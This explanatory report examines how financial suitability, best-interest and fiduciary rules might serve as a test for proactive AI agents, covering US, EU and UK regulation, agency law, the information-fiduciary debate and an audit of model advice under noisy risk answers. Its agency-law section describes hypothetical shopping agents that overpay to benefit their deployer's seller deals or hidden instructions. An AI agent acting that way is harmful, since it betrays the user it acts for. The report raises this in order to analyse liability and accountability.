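# Suitability duties as a test for AI agents that anticipate and act on user preferences

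## Suitability rules and proactive AI agents

A suitability duty is a legal rule that requires a financial adviser to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation fits the customer. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and many other jurisdictions have such rules, all developed for people who recommend shares, bonds and funds to others. Technology companies now offer AI systems that do something similar for a much wider range of decisions. These systems, called proactive agents, infer what a user probably wants from the user's messages, calendar and past requests, and start tasks without a specific request. Most of what they do falls outside the suitability rules, because the rules cover investments and the agents also sort mail, watch prices, make bookings and shop.

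### Why the law regulates advice

People go to a financial adviser because they cannot judge the product, which means that they usually cannot judge the advice either. Someone who buys a fund may not learn for twenty years whether it was a good choice, and even then will struggle to tell bad advice from bad luck. FINRA, the self-regulatory body that oversees brokers in the United States, gave much the same reason when it announced its present suitability rule in 2011. Customers may rely on a broker's expertise, it said, so brokers should answer for what they recommend, whether or not a trade follows. FINRA's notice cites a 2004 decision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, under which a recommendation does not become suitable just because the customer went along with it.

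The other reason is that banks and insurers often pay the intermediaries who place their products. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa, notes that consumer advocates see a danger of conflicts of interest in those payments. A conflict of interest is any interest of the adviser or the firm that could lead them to put something other than the customer's interest first. Matheson's *The Retail Investment Strategy*, from the law firm, summarises research for the EU institutions that found high product costs, uneven standards of advice, opaque documents and commissions that influenced what advisers sold. Customers who can't judge a fund may not notice that an adviser chose it for the commission, and they would have less need to notice if their adviser had no such conflict.

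### Three levels of duty

Suppose a fund fits a customer's goals and appetite for risk, charges 1.5% a year and pays the adviser a commission. A nearly identical fund charges 0.3% and pays the adviser nothing. If both earn 5% a year before charges, $10,000 grows over twenty years to about $19,900 in the first fund and about $25,100 in the second. The first fund is costly but acceptable, and the three levels of duty treat it differently.

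Under a suitability duty, the adviser may recommend the costly fund because it fits the customer and the duty does not require the best product available. A stricter best-interest duty requires the recommendation to serve the customer's interest without putting the adviser's first. The adviser must therefore weigh the fund's cost against reasonably available alternatives and have a reason other than the commission for passing over the cheaper fund. A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of loyalty and care that binds someone who exercises judgment on another's behalf. It also requires the adviser to remove the conflict of interest or explain it fully enough for the client to give informed consent, and often to keep checking that the fund still serves the client.

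These levels differ in degree, and they overlap. The 2004 decision that FINRA cites was about suitability, yet it required a broker's recommendations to be "consistent with his customer's best interests". The levels differ most clearly in how they treat the adviser's pay and in whether any duty continues after the sale.

### The main rules

| Rule | Whom it binds | In force | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
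| FINRA Rule 2090 | US brokers | 9 July 2012 | Know your customer |
| FINRA Rule 2111 | US brokers, where Reg BI does not apply | 9 July 2012 | Suitability |
| Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI) | US brokers, for retail customers | 30 June 2020 | Best interest |
| Investment Advisers Act | US investment advisers | 1940 | Fiduciary |
| MiFID II | EU investment firms | 3 January 2018 | Suitability, with a general best-interest duty |
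| UK suitability rules | UK investment firms | 3 January 2018 in their MiFID II form | Suitability, with a general best-interest duty |
| UK Consumer Duty | UK financial firms, for retail customers | 31 July 2023 | Good outcomes |

Rule 2090 requires a broker to learn the essential facts about every customer from the day the account opens, even if the broker never recommends anything. "Know your customer" here means this duty to learn the facts that advice and service need; banks use the same phrase for identity checks against money laundering, which are a different matter. Rule 2111 then governs the recommendation. Its text, FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, lists what belongs in a customer profile, the set of facts on which advice must rest: age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash, risk tolerance, and anything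 else the customer discloses. The rule has three components:

- Reasonable-basis suitability: the broker understands the product well enough to believe that it suits at least some investors.
- Customer-specific suitability: the broker has grounds to believe that it suits this customer, given the profile.
- Quantitative suitability: a series of recommendations, each acceptable alone, is not excessive when taken together.

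Rule 2111 no longer covers most households. FINRA's *Suitability* explains that the rule does not apply to recommendations that fall under Reg BI, the SEC's rule for brokers who advise retail customers. Rule 2111 now matters mainly for institutions and other customers outside that group. Reg BI keeps its three components in a stricter form, replacing suitability with the customer's best interest.

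Reg BI has four obligations. Under the disclosure obligation, the broker must give the customer the material facts about fees, services and conflicts in writing. The three components reappear in the care obligation, which requires the broker to understand a product's risks, rewards and costs and reasonably believe that it serves this customer. The conflict of interest obligation requires the firm to have written policies for finding its conflicts and disclosing, reducing or removing them, and it bans sales contests and quotas tied to particular securities over a limited period. The compliance obligation requires policies and procedures for complying with the rule as a whole.

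Investment advisers, who typically charge for advice rather than for each trade, are covered by a different law, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that the Act reflects a fiduciary relationship. In 2019 the SEC restated the fiduciary duty as one of care and loyalty that applies throughout the relationship and whose extent depends on what the adviser and client have agreed.

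Under MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, a firm that advises a client or manages the client's portfolio must find out the client's knowledge and experience, finances and objectives, and may recommend only what suits the client. It also has a broader duty to act honestly, fairly and professionally in the client's best interests. The directive distinguishes risk tolerance, which is how much risk a person is willing to take, from risk capacity, which is how much loss that person can afford. The UK kept very similar suitability rules after leaving the EU and then added the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. That duty covers product design, price, communications and customer support even when nobody gives advice, so of these rules it comes closest to governing how a company builds a service.

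On 24 May 2023, the European Commission proposed tightening the EU rules through its Retail Investment Strategy. The package consisted of a directive and a regulation on the key information document, a short fact sheet for packaged investment products. According to Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy*, the directive would have changed suitability assessments and the tests for inducements, which are payments from product makers to those who sell or recommend their products. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the text in December 2025, and most people expected the final vote in Parliament to be a formality. On 12 November 2026, the Parliament adopted the regulation but rejected the directive by 300 votes to 286.

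Critics objected to the directive for opposing reasons. The Social Democrat René Repasi said it would have overloaded consumers with information and complained that it left out a ban on commissions, Ostfriesen-Zeitung reported, while the conservative Markus Ferber objected to further layers of regulation. New rules for people who promote investments on social media were dropped along with the directive. Renew Europe, the political group whose member led the negotiations for Parliament, describes these rules as delayed indefinitely in its statement *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026).

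The file is now with the Council of member states, according to *Plenary round-up* (EPRS, 2026), a note from the Parliament's research service. Mulder (2026) reported on 4 December that a paper called "RIS Essentials" proposes dropping the new inducement test and the value-for-money checks on distributors. Mulder was writing in *EU Friday*, a Brussels newsletter that openly mocks the idea. Until the EU passes new rules, MiFID II's existing suitability rules stay as they are.

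### What a proactive agent does

OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as always-on agents that keep working between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. OpenAI is both the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which offers the agent to users. With other agents, the developer and deployer may be different companies.

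ChatGPT can read a user's connected iCloud mail and calendar, and in the United States it can also connect to financial accounts and, on some paid plans, to a credit report. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources for memory, depending on the user's plan and region. Some of this material consists of stated preferences, meaning what users say they want. Much of the rest is behaviour and other data that a system can use to infer their preferences.

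A proactive agent's predictions about its user are harder to observe from outside. The agent is built around a language model that software runs repeatedly. On each run, the model receives the user's goal, some relevant memories and whatever has changed, such as a new email. It then produces a message to the user or an instruction to a tool, or it does nothing. The software carries out any instruction and feeds the result into the next run. This process need not produce a separate prediction, which someone could check, that the user would welcome a given step.

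OpenAI had tried a simpler version of this a year earlier with Pulse, a feature that prompted the user first. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) quoted OpenAI executive Fidji Simo saying it would help people make progress "even when you don't think — or know how — to ask". Axios also reported that some users already found ChatGPT's persistent memory intrusive.

Dots go further because they can act. Each has its own cloud computer. Since late October, some US subscribers have been able to text their dot, and it texts them unprompted with updates that may be relevant. On 2 December, OpenAI added website sign-in through a password manager and a view in which users can watch, stop or redirect background work, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). In the United States, subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the cheaper plan, can now also make purchases inside ChatGPT, with their approval.

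Ortiz, a reporter who had been sceptical of agents, says she opened the Dots tab, set up a dot and then received notifications about things it had noticed, without entering anything else. Some of them "honestly amazed" her. This is one reviewer's experience, but it shows how little a user may need to tell the agent before it starts. A broker would have to make a reasonable effort to gather a customer profile before recommending anything.

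The number of people who use Dots is unclear, and Ortiz gives no figure. At launch, OpenAI offered Dots only to adults on its more expensive plans and excluded individual subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The December expansion added Plus subscribers and those European markets.

Meta's personal agent, Muse, ranked first in Apple's App Store on 22 September 2026, ahead of ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. Shopping is a large part of its appeal. A retail analyst told CBS News that people want to hand over chores such as comparing deals across sites and finding products. The ranking shows that Muse was popular that month, but not how many people use it.

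### The duty as a test

Both reasons for regulating advice also apply to these agents. Users often cannot judge whether an agent has chosen well, especially when they never saw the alternatives, and the company behind the agent may earn money from the agent's choices. Advice can fall under the existing duty even when software gives it. FINRA wrote in 2011 that it makes no difference whether a person or a computer program starts the communication. Most agents fall outside the rules because of their subject matter.

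An agent with access to a woman's email and bank account might find idle money and several messages about flats for sale, conclude that she is saving for a deposit, and recommend a savings account that locks the money away for a year. It might also start sending her a progress report every morning. A reviewer using the parts of the suitability duty as a test could check whether the agent considered the lock-in, whether the account matched her profile, whether the bank paid the agent's deployer, and whether daily messages were too frequent.

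But the messages about flats concerned her brother, and she needs the cash in March, so the recommendation fits a profile that is wrong. The morning reports raise a different problem. They benefit the deployer even if no bank pays for them, because they bring her back to the app each day. This is an engagement incentive, which means that a company gains when users spend more time with a product or return to it more often, whether or not this helps them. Rules developed around commissions may not cover it. If a reviewer tested such an agent against each part of the suitability duty, which problems would the test catch, and which would it miss?

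## When a suitability duty applies and who owes it

A US broker owes a suitability duty when making a recommendation, but not when only carrying out a customer's orders. FINRA and the SEC have both declined to define "recommendation" exactly, and instead decide each case on its facts.

### What counts as a recommendation

The fullest guidance is *Notice to Members 01-23* (2001), which NASD, FINRA's predecessor, issued in the early years of online trading. The test is whether a message, given its content, context and presentation, would reasonably look like a "call to action". This test is objective, so the broker's intentions are not decisive. The more closely a firm tailors the message to one customer or a small group, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. NASAA (2001), the association of state securities regulators, distinguished largely neutral information from something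 targeted or even personalised.

NASD's definition of a recommendation excludes a website with a library of research reports, even if the reports contain advice to buy or sell, and a search tool that customers direct themselves. It includes a tool that takes a customer's age, finances, risk tolerance and goal and then displays specific securities to buy. It also includes a suggestion that a firm sends after mining a customer's financial or online activity, "whether or not known by the customer". NASD was writing about brokerage websites, but the last example describes a proactive agent fairly well. A disclaimer does not help the firm if the message would still reasonably look like a recommendation.

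Customers who place orders on their own initiative get no such protection. NASD confirmed that a firm acting solely as an order-taker has no suitability obligation. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* give the same answer for a trade in a self-directed account that the firm did not recommend.

Advice to do nothing can count as a recommendation. Under Rule 2111, the broker has to give that advice explicitly, so silence about a holding is not enough. FINRA explains that a call centre that tells a customer she may keep her investments at the firm has not advised her that she should. Under Reg BI, however, if a broker has agreed to monitor an account every quarter, each review that ends in silence is an implicit recommendation to hold, according to the SEC's compliance guide for small firms, *Regulation Best Interest* (2019). A broker who reviews the account without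 such an agreement takes on no duty by staying silent.

### Four things an agent might do

Suppose an agent that helps a retired man with his investments reminds him that a bond matures on Friday. Under NASD's guidance, notice of an approaching maturity is not a recommendation as long as the customer chooses which alerts to receive. When a proactive agent makes that choice instead, the reminder is closer to a recommendation, because NASD told firms to look carefully at unrequested information about a particular security. If the agent adds that a certain fund would pay him more than the bond did, it is making a recommendation.

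The agent might instead show him a ranked list of funds. If he asked for every bond fund on the market in order of cost, the agent has only run a search. If it ranked the funds by how well they seem to fit what it has read in his email, the list resembles NASD's example of the tool that uses personal details to pick specific securities. Most rankings by a personal agent will be tailored in this way, because people use such agents to get results that suit them.

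A prepared order is a purchase that the agent has filled in and left for the user to approve. When the order shows a named fund, an amount and a button, the call to action is very clear. The agent would be an order-taker only if the user had already chosen the fund and the amount. Purchases in ChatGPT, which need the user's approval, are also prepared orders, and whether they resemble recommendations depends on who picked the item.

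When an agent completes a purchase, there may be no message to judge as a recommendation. FINRA and the SEC have partly addressed this problem for brokers by treating a trade made without informing the customer as an implicit recommendation. But an agent with standing permission to buy is doing what its user allowed, so it is better compared to someone who manages the user's money.

### From advice to discretion

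US law draws this distinction through discretion, which is authority to decide for a client without asking each time. Brokers stay outside the Investment Advisers Act only if their advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and they receive no special compensation for it. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding the Solely Incidental Prong of the Broker-Dealer Exclusion* (2019) concludes that advice is not solely incidental if the broker has unlimited discretion. Such a broker is "no longer providing advice but making investment decisions", according to a summary by Interactive Brokers.

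A broker can exercise limited discretion and still be acting as a broker, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC's 'Solely Incidental' Broker-Dealer Exclusion* (2019). For example, the broker may choose when to execute a customer's order, or buy a bond of a rating and maturity the customer has specified. The same distinction works for AI agents. A user who tells an agent to reorder printer ink whenever it costs less than $40 leaves it little to decide, while one who tells it to look after the household finances makes it something like a portfolio manager.

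So an agent that acts without recommending can fall outside a test based on recommendations, even though it has more power over the user's affairs than an agent that asks first. A test modelled on the manager's duty would cover the agent's decisions, including decisions to do nothing, for as long as the agent has its authority. MiFID II is the more useful model because its suitability rule covers portfolio management as well as advice, so a regulator can apply it without first finding a recommendation. Reg BI's treatment of agreed monitoring is useful for the same reason. If a user has asked an agent to watch his investments, a month without trades may include a series of decisions not to trade.

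### Regulators on general-purpose assistants

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) believes that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit but that tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). In *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, the FCA's chief data officer, Rusu (2026), asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when their systems produce financial information or advice. She wanted the FCA to make the existing boundary clear rather than "simply to expand our remit", as Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) quoted her.

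Many users do not know where that boundary is. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. EconoTimes reported that about 80% of the less experienced respondents had used AI for help with investing, and that 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. In a separate survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% correctly said that someone who takes investment advice from a general-purpose tool would have no formal route to redress.

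*Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026), a solicitor's opinion piece, disputed the FCA's conclusion that users of general-purpose AI receive no regulated advice. A month later, *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* (Hughes, 2026) reported that members of the House of Lords had challenged the regulator over bringing such platforms within its rules. The FCA's distinction depends on what a company built a tool for, whereas NASD's test depends on how a message looks to the customer. An assistant that knows a user's age, savings and plans and then names a fund would therefore meet NASD's description of a recommendation whatever its maker intended, although NASD's rule bound only brokers.

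The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), published in July and led by FCA executive director Sheldon Mills, expects AI to "recommend actions, initiate transactions, and execute decisions within agreed parameters". Mills recommended that the FCA launch a short study of general-purpose models outside its regulatory boundary within three to six months. According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the FCA would then amend its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary, or change nothing. A request to the government looks unlikely for now. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reported on 22 October that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, had ruled out advocating new legislation. The FCA does plan to work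 with AI companies on a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability.

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that the Act does not cover publishers of impersonal newsletters, but an assistant that answers from a user's own mail and bank records is hard to call impersonal. In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest in predictive technology that would have bound brokers and advisers, but not the makers of assistants for the general public. It withdrew them in June 2025. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner put forward a draft bill in June 2026, the AI AGENT Act, that would bar agents from benefiting their providers to the user's detriment. The bill covers agents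 in general, not only those that deal with investments.

Under EU law, investment advice means a personal recommendation, one that a firm presents as suitable for the person or bases on that person's circumstances. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, told investment firms in May 2024 that their MiFID II duties still apply when they or their staff use AI, including public tools such as ChatGPT. In March 2025 it warned retail investors about relying on such tools. Neither statement applies the suitability rules to makers of general-purpose assistants.

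### Why agency law does not settle the matter

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains why placing a duty on the AI agent itself would not work. Legally, agency is a fiduciary relationship that begins when one person, the principal, asks another to act for them and under their control, and the other agrees. Software cannot agree in that sense. Courts also cannot fine or imprison it, so it does not face the threat of penalties that helps keep human agents honest.

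The duty also does not pass automatically to the company behind the software, because a developer does not agree to act as each user's agent merely by supplying a product. *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ZwillGen, describes developers as owing duties to their shareholders, and perhaps to the businesses that deploy their models, but not to users. Product liability fills this gap poorly, because a product can be safe and work exactly as its maker intended while still favouring the maker's interests over the user's.

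Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, answers the objection that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer by saying that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy the agent. This answer does not yet explain why those companies should owe the duty.

Agency law may still be a useful standard where no agency relationship exists, because it has long dealt with incomplete instructions. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who will pay up to $100 to have a document delivered by 10 a.m. One carrier charges $95 and another, less reliable at the time, charges $75. A human agent who picks the $95 carrier has probably acted within implied authority, which covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to need. If the agent spends $150 without authority, the agent owes the principal the extra $50. An AI agent can make the same mistake, but nobody owes the principal that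 money unless the law or a contract makes a company responsible.

Loyalty is the harder case. A user asks for an item under $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and at $450. It buys the more expensive one because the company that deploys it has a deal with the seller. The price is within the user's limit, so he may never notice. Riedl and Desai point out that a human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. They expect existing payment systems to catch many of the plainer errors, since a bank can often reverse a purchase that the customer never authorised. But that doesn't help a user who never notices that the agent overpaid.

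Their remedy is for developers to train agents to be loyal to the user and to tell sellers whom they represent. They present this as good practice that courts might later take into account, and they leave open how far the companies that train or deploy an agent would be liable.

### An undertaking made through design

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the developer of an AI assistant has a fiduciary relationship with the user. The developer has continuing discretion over things that matter to the user, such as time, attention and the ability to make decisions. The user cannot tell how the developer uses that discretion because they cannot inspect the training or the monitoring. Over months, they also come to rely on the assistant as it accumulates history and personal details. Lange concedes that discretion over another person's interests is not enough,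 since employers have it over employees without being their fiduciaries. The relationship becomes fiduciary because the developer commits itself, openly or implicitly, to serving the user's interest, and the user has good reason to depend on that commitment.

On this argument, the developer gives its undertaking through the product. An assistant built for advice or support appears attentive and concerned for the user, which invites the user to rely on the company that maintains it. Contract terms that deny this commitment do not necessarily cancel it. The undertaking is stronger when the product deals with sensitive matters, invites more disclosure and encourages longer use. Once it is strong enough, the developer owes duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and only what each duty requires varies by product. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant meets this threshold in ordinary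 use, once someone has used it for months, given it custom instructions and trusted it with personal context.

Designing an agent to seem attentive may not amount to an undertaking to put the user's interests first. A shop assistant can be attentive, ask what customers need and remember them, but nobody concludes that the shop has promised to put their interests before its own. Lange's argument is more persuasive for proactive agents than for chatbots, because an agent also asks for access to accounts and permission to make decisions. Taking charge of someone's affairs looks much more like what trustees and managers do, whatever the tone of the agent's messages.

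The disclaimers the FCA wants would warn users, but they would also make it harder for a user to show that relying on the assistant was reasonable. Lange is arguing about what developers owe their users and how they should organise themselves to meet those obligations, not about what a user could win in court.

### The information-fiduciary debate

Proposals of this kind predate AI agents. In 2016 the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin argued that companies which collect personal data and invite people to trust them with it are "information fiduciaries", which would owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. These duties would be narrower than a doctor's or lawyer's, and the companies could still sell advertising.

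Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that Facebook's directors already owed duties to the corporation and its shareholders under Delaware law, and that nearly all of the company's revenue came from advertising that depended on gathering data and holding attention. Doctors have conflicts of interest too, but they normally earn a living by treating patients well. An advertising platform's conflict with its users comes from the way it makes its money. A duty strong enough to resolve that conflict in users' favour would force the company to give up its business model, which Balkin was not proposing. Under a weaker duty, the company would promise users loyalty but still profit from breaking that promise.

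Khan and Pozen also found the duty vague. Balkin would forbid companies to manipulate users or betray their trust but let them target advertising, and it is hard to tell when targeted advertising becomes manipulation or betrayal. Billions of users want different things, and it was unclear who would enforce the duty for them.

Their third objection, a political one, was that calling a dominant platform a fiduciary likens it to doctors and lawyers and accepts its power over users as long as it behaves well. Legislators who had imposed fiduciary duties might feel less need to break up the company or restrict its business model. Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain had themselves suggested in 2016 that companies that accepted the duties might receive federal protection from differing state laws. A duty on those terms could leave users worse off if it displaced stricter rules.

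Balkin replied in 2020 that directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a legal duty to users would limit what they can do for shareholders, as any other law does. He also meant the duty to work alongside antitrust and privacy law. The corporate-law scholar Andrew Tuch added that fiduciary duties to customers are not unusual for companies with shareholders. Listed asset managers, for instance, owe them to the clients whose money they manage.

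Tuch's example shows that the two sets of duties can coexist. But an asset manager's clients pay for the service itself, so the example is weaker evidence for a company whose income depends on the conflict. An agent funded by subscriptions is closer to the asset manager, although its maker still gains from keeping users engaged, which Lange also treats as a conflict. An agent funded by advertisers and sellers is closer to Facebook. Vagueness is a smaller problem for an agent with a definite task, because a reviewer can judge its loyalty against a specific request, such as finding the cheapest flight before noon.

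The political objection is the hardest to answer. Lange limits the proposal to assistants that people use over long periods and offers it as a complement to regulation and competition policy. But a company could still accept duties on those terms and then cite them against any stronger rules a legislature considered.

### Split control and local models

When different companies develop and deploy an agent, Lange would assign the duties according to control, so companies that share control would share the duties. Genasci Smith and colleagues would make both developers and deployers fiduciaries, especially in high-stakes fields. US pension law already works somewhat like this. ZwillGen notes that a company providing services to a pension plan becomes a fiduciary to the extent that it has discretion over the plan's assets or gives investment advice for a fee, even if it has no direct relationship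 with each member.

Two variations on a story in Riedl and Desai show how the division could work. In both, a shopping agent passes over the cheaper of two identical record players. If it does so because the developer's training gave it a preference for sellers who oppose animal cruelty, the fault lies with the developer. If the company that deploys it has written a hidden instruction to favour certain sellers, the fault lies with that company. The purchase and the loss to the user may be the same in both cases, so someone would need the agent's instructions and some knowledge of its training to tell who was at fault.

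A human supervisor may not solve the problem. ZwillGen imagines one adviser nominally responsible for 10,000 AI-managed accounts. The adviser could hardly exercise judgment over any particular decision, so naming them as the responsible person would add little to the firm's duty.

Lange sets aside open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, when users run or modify them on their own. The case for a continuing duty is weakest here, because the developer cannot monitor, change or withdraw such a copy, and the user may have written its instructions. But many arrangements are only partly local. Someone can run an open-source agent at home that sends each decision to a model on a company's servers, and that company still controls how the model behaves. If everything runs on the user's own computer, the user may be the only one left who could owe the duty.

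## Asking customers what they want

Anyone who owes a suitability duty must first learn about the customer. Brokers do this mainly by asking questions, and regulators have told them which facts to ask for, how hard to try and what to do when a customer will not answer. Knowing how far to trust the answers is harder, and a recent audit of AI models found that the degree of trust can change the advice a great deal.

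### The facts in a customer profile

Rule 2111 lists some facts that are matters of record, such as age, tax status and other investments, and others that depend on the customer's plans. In guidance from 2012, FINRA defined time horizon as the months, years or decades a customer expects to invest for a particular goal. It defined liquidity needs as the extent to which the customer wants or is obliged to hold investments that can be turned into cash quickly without a large loss or penalty. Risk tolerance is an attitude, so the customer is usually the only source for it.

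A broker must use "reasonable diligence" to obtain and analyse every fact on the list. FINRA's rule lets a broker leave out a fact only if the broker has a reasonable basis for believing that it is irrelevant to the customer and documents that belief "with specificity". A firm may make and document this judgment once for a whole category of customers. The rule also forbids a broker to recommend an investment without grounds for believing that the customer can afford it, even if the customer has a large appetite for risk.

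According to the guidance, asking the customer is ordinarily enough to satisfy reasonable diligence. The broker may generally rely on the reply unless the questions were badly confusing, the customer shows clear signs of diminished mental capacity, or something else suggests that the information is wrong. If a customer chooses objectives that seem to conflict, such as rapid growth and no losses, the firm should find out what the customer means.

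Most of this list is irrelevant to an agent that books hotels, but the method would still work. Someone would have to write down which facts matter for each kind of task, and the agent would have to look for each one or have a recorded reason not to. The agent that recommended a locked savings account to a woman who needed her cash in March would have failed this test. Liquidity needs are on FINRA's list, and asking when she expected to spend the money would have prevented the mistake.

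### When a fact is missing

A customer may decline to tell a broker about investments at another firm. Under FINRA's guidance, the broker may not assume what those investments are. The broker must consider whether the remaining facts give a good enough understanding of the customer, and may make the recommendation if they do.

The EU rule is stricter in form. *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, the version the UK kept, states that a firm that does not obtain the information it needs "shall not recommend" anything to the client. An official answer from 2016, reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, applies the rule to clients who are unwilling to disclose their finances in full. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) add that a questionnaire should generally not let the client skip questions, particularly about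 finances.

In practice the two approaches are more alike than they look, because the EU rule requires only "necessary" information, which depends on the product, the service and the client. If an investment is hard to sell, the firm must know how long the client is prepared to hold it. ESMA expects firms to learn more about older or inexperienced clients, and more about someone who wants advice on a whole portfolio than about someone investing a small part of it. A firm may ask the client fewer questions when the product is simple, but the product must suit the client just as well.

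The Retail Investment Strategy would have loosened one of these requirements. A&O Shearman's *Council of EU and EP reach provisional agreement on proposed retail investment* explains that, under the deal of December 2025, advisers would no longer have had to assess a client's knowledge and experience before recommending diversified, non-complex and cost-efficient products. Advisers still have to make that assessment because the Parliament rejected the directive in November.

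A proactive agent will often lack a fact when the user is not there to supply it. Under the EU rule, it would have to ask first or do nothing. Applying this to every small task would defeat the purpose of the agent, since people use one partly to avoid being asked. The rule becomes workable if the information required is proportionate to the stakes. An agent needs to know very little to reorder printer ink, but much more to put someone's savings where they can't be withdrawn. The necessary facts should be listed before the agent acts, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a missing one did not matter.

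### Why ESMA warns against self-assessment

ESMA tells firms to make sure that client information is reliable "without unduly relying on clients' self-assessment". It worries mainly that people overestimate how much they know. It thinks the danger may be greater when they answer through an automated system, with little or no contact with staff who might notice.

The remedy is to replace questions about how clients see themselves with questions about facts or concrete situations:

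- A firm should not ask whether a client understands a type of product. It should ask multiple-choice questions that have right answers.
- It should not ask whether the client feels experienced enough. It should ask which products the client has traded, how often and how recently.
- It should not ask whether the client has enough money to invest. It should ask about income and debts.
- It should not ask whether the client is comfortable with risk. It should ask how large a loss the client would accept over a given period.

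Firms should also compare the answers with one another. If a client knows little about investing but wants to take large risks, ESMA expects the firm to contact the client about the mismatch. If a firm fills in some answers from the client's past transactions, it must let the client check and correct them.

When advice is automated, ESMA wants firms to tell clients that their answers directly affect the recommendation, and to describe any other information the firm uses. People may answer more carefully if they know that their savings depend on it. A personal agent, by contrast, may treat a passing remark it stored months ago as a preference. The user had no reason to choose those words carefully and may not know that the agent is using them.

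Unlike knowledge, experience and income, risk tolerance cannot be checked against anything outside the client's own opinion. Even when a question mentions a specific loss, the client still has to predict how that loss would feel. More concrete questions do not necessarily produce more reliable answers, either. Miles Kimball, Claudia Sahm and Matthew Shapiro studied survey questions about hypothetical gambles with a person's income, and estimated in 2008 that errors in answering contributed more to the variation in replies than true differences in risk tolerance did.

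### One person, two answers

In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how much people's answers to a risk question change and how those changes affect the advice AI models give. They began with the Survey of Consumer Finances, in which the US Federal Reserve interviewed households in 2007 and again in 2009. Both times, interviewers asked how much financial risk the person was willing to take. The four possible answers ranged from taking substantial risks in the hope of substantial returns to "Not willing to take any financial risks".

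In 3,712 households, the same person answered both times. Of these respondents, 41% gave a different answer in 2009, and 7.5% moved by two levels or more. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.47, where 1 means the first answer predicted the second perfectly and 0 means it did not predict it at all.

The 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews, so some people probably changed their minds for good reasons. The average answer hardly changed, which rules out a general retreat from risk, but changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out. The authors therefore also used a study from Basel and Berlin in which participants rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. In the Berlin group, about a third of people changed their rating by two points or more, and the correlation between the two ratings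 was 0.54.

For the audit, Bakshi and colleagues took 800 of the American households, all with at least $5,000 in financial assets. Each profile gave the person's age, education, income, net worth, financial assets and answer to the risk question. Every profile had two versions, which differed only in whether that answer came from 2007 or 2009. The researchers gave both versions to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Mistral, and asked what percentage of the person's financial assets should be in stocks.

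When the two answers differed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When a model received exactly the same prompt twice, the share moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Nearly all of the movement therefore came from the answer rather than from randomness in the models. The models rely heavily on stated risk tolerance. For someone with $50,000, a change of 30 points moves $15,000 into or out of stocks.

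The paper also tested telling the models that they were fiduciaries who must act in the client's best interest. Across the 100 households in this test, including those whose answer had stayed the same, the average movement was 13 to 19 points with the instruction and 12 to 18 without it. This makes sense, because a duty of loyalty guards against favouring someone else's interests, whereas the models were taking one uncertain answer at face value.

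The problem was worst for younger people. Across all 800 households, the recommended share moved by an average of 20 points for people under 40 and 10 points for people aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also reacted more strongly to these changes because they limited how much stock they recommended to older clients. Less wealthy households also received less stable advice, but most of that gap disappeared once the authors allowed for age, income and education.

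The audit measured recommendations, not what happened to anyone's money. It also doesn't show that AI models give worse advice than people, because a human adviser who relied as much on one answer would have the same problem.

### Correcting for an unreliable answer

The customer's answer carries some information, so it should have some weight in the advice. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that weight with a formula adapted from one that Truman Kelley published in 1927 for educational tests.

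Suppose each answer, x, is the person's true attitude plus noise unrelated to the attitude or to the other facts in the profile. Two answers from the same person then share the attitude but not the noise, so the correlation between them, r, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences in attitude. In the American survey, r is 0.47, so the remaining 0.53 is noise.

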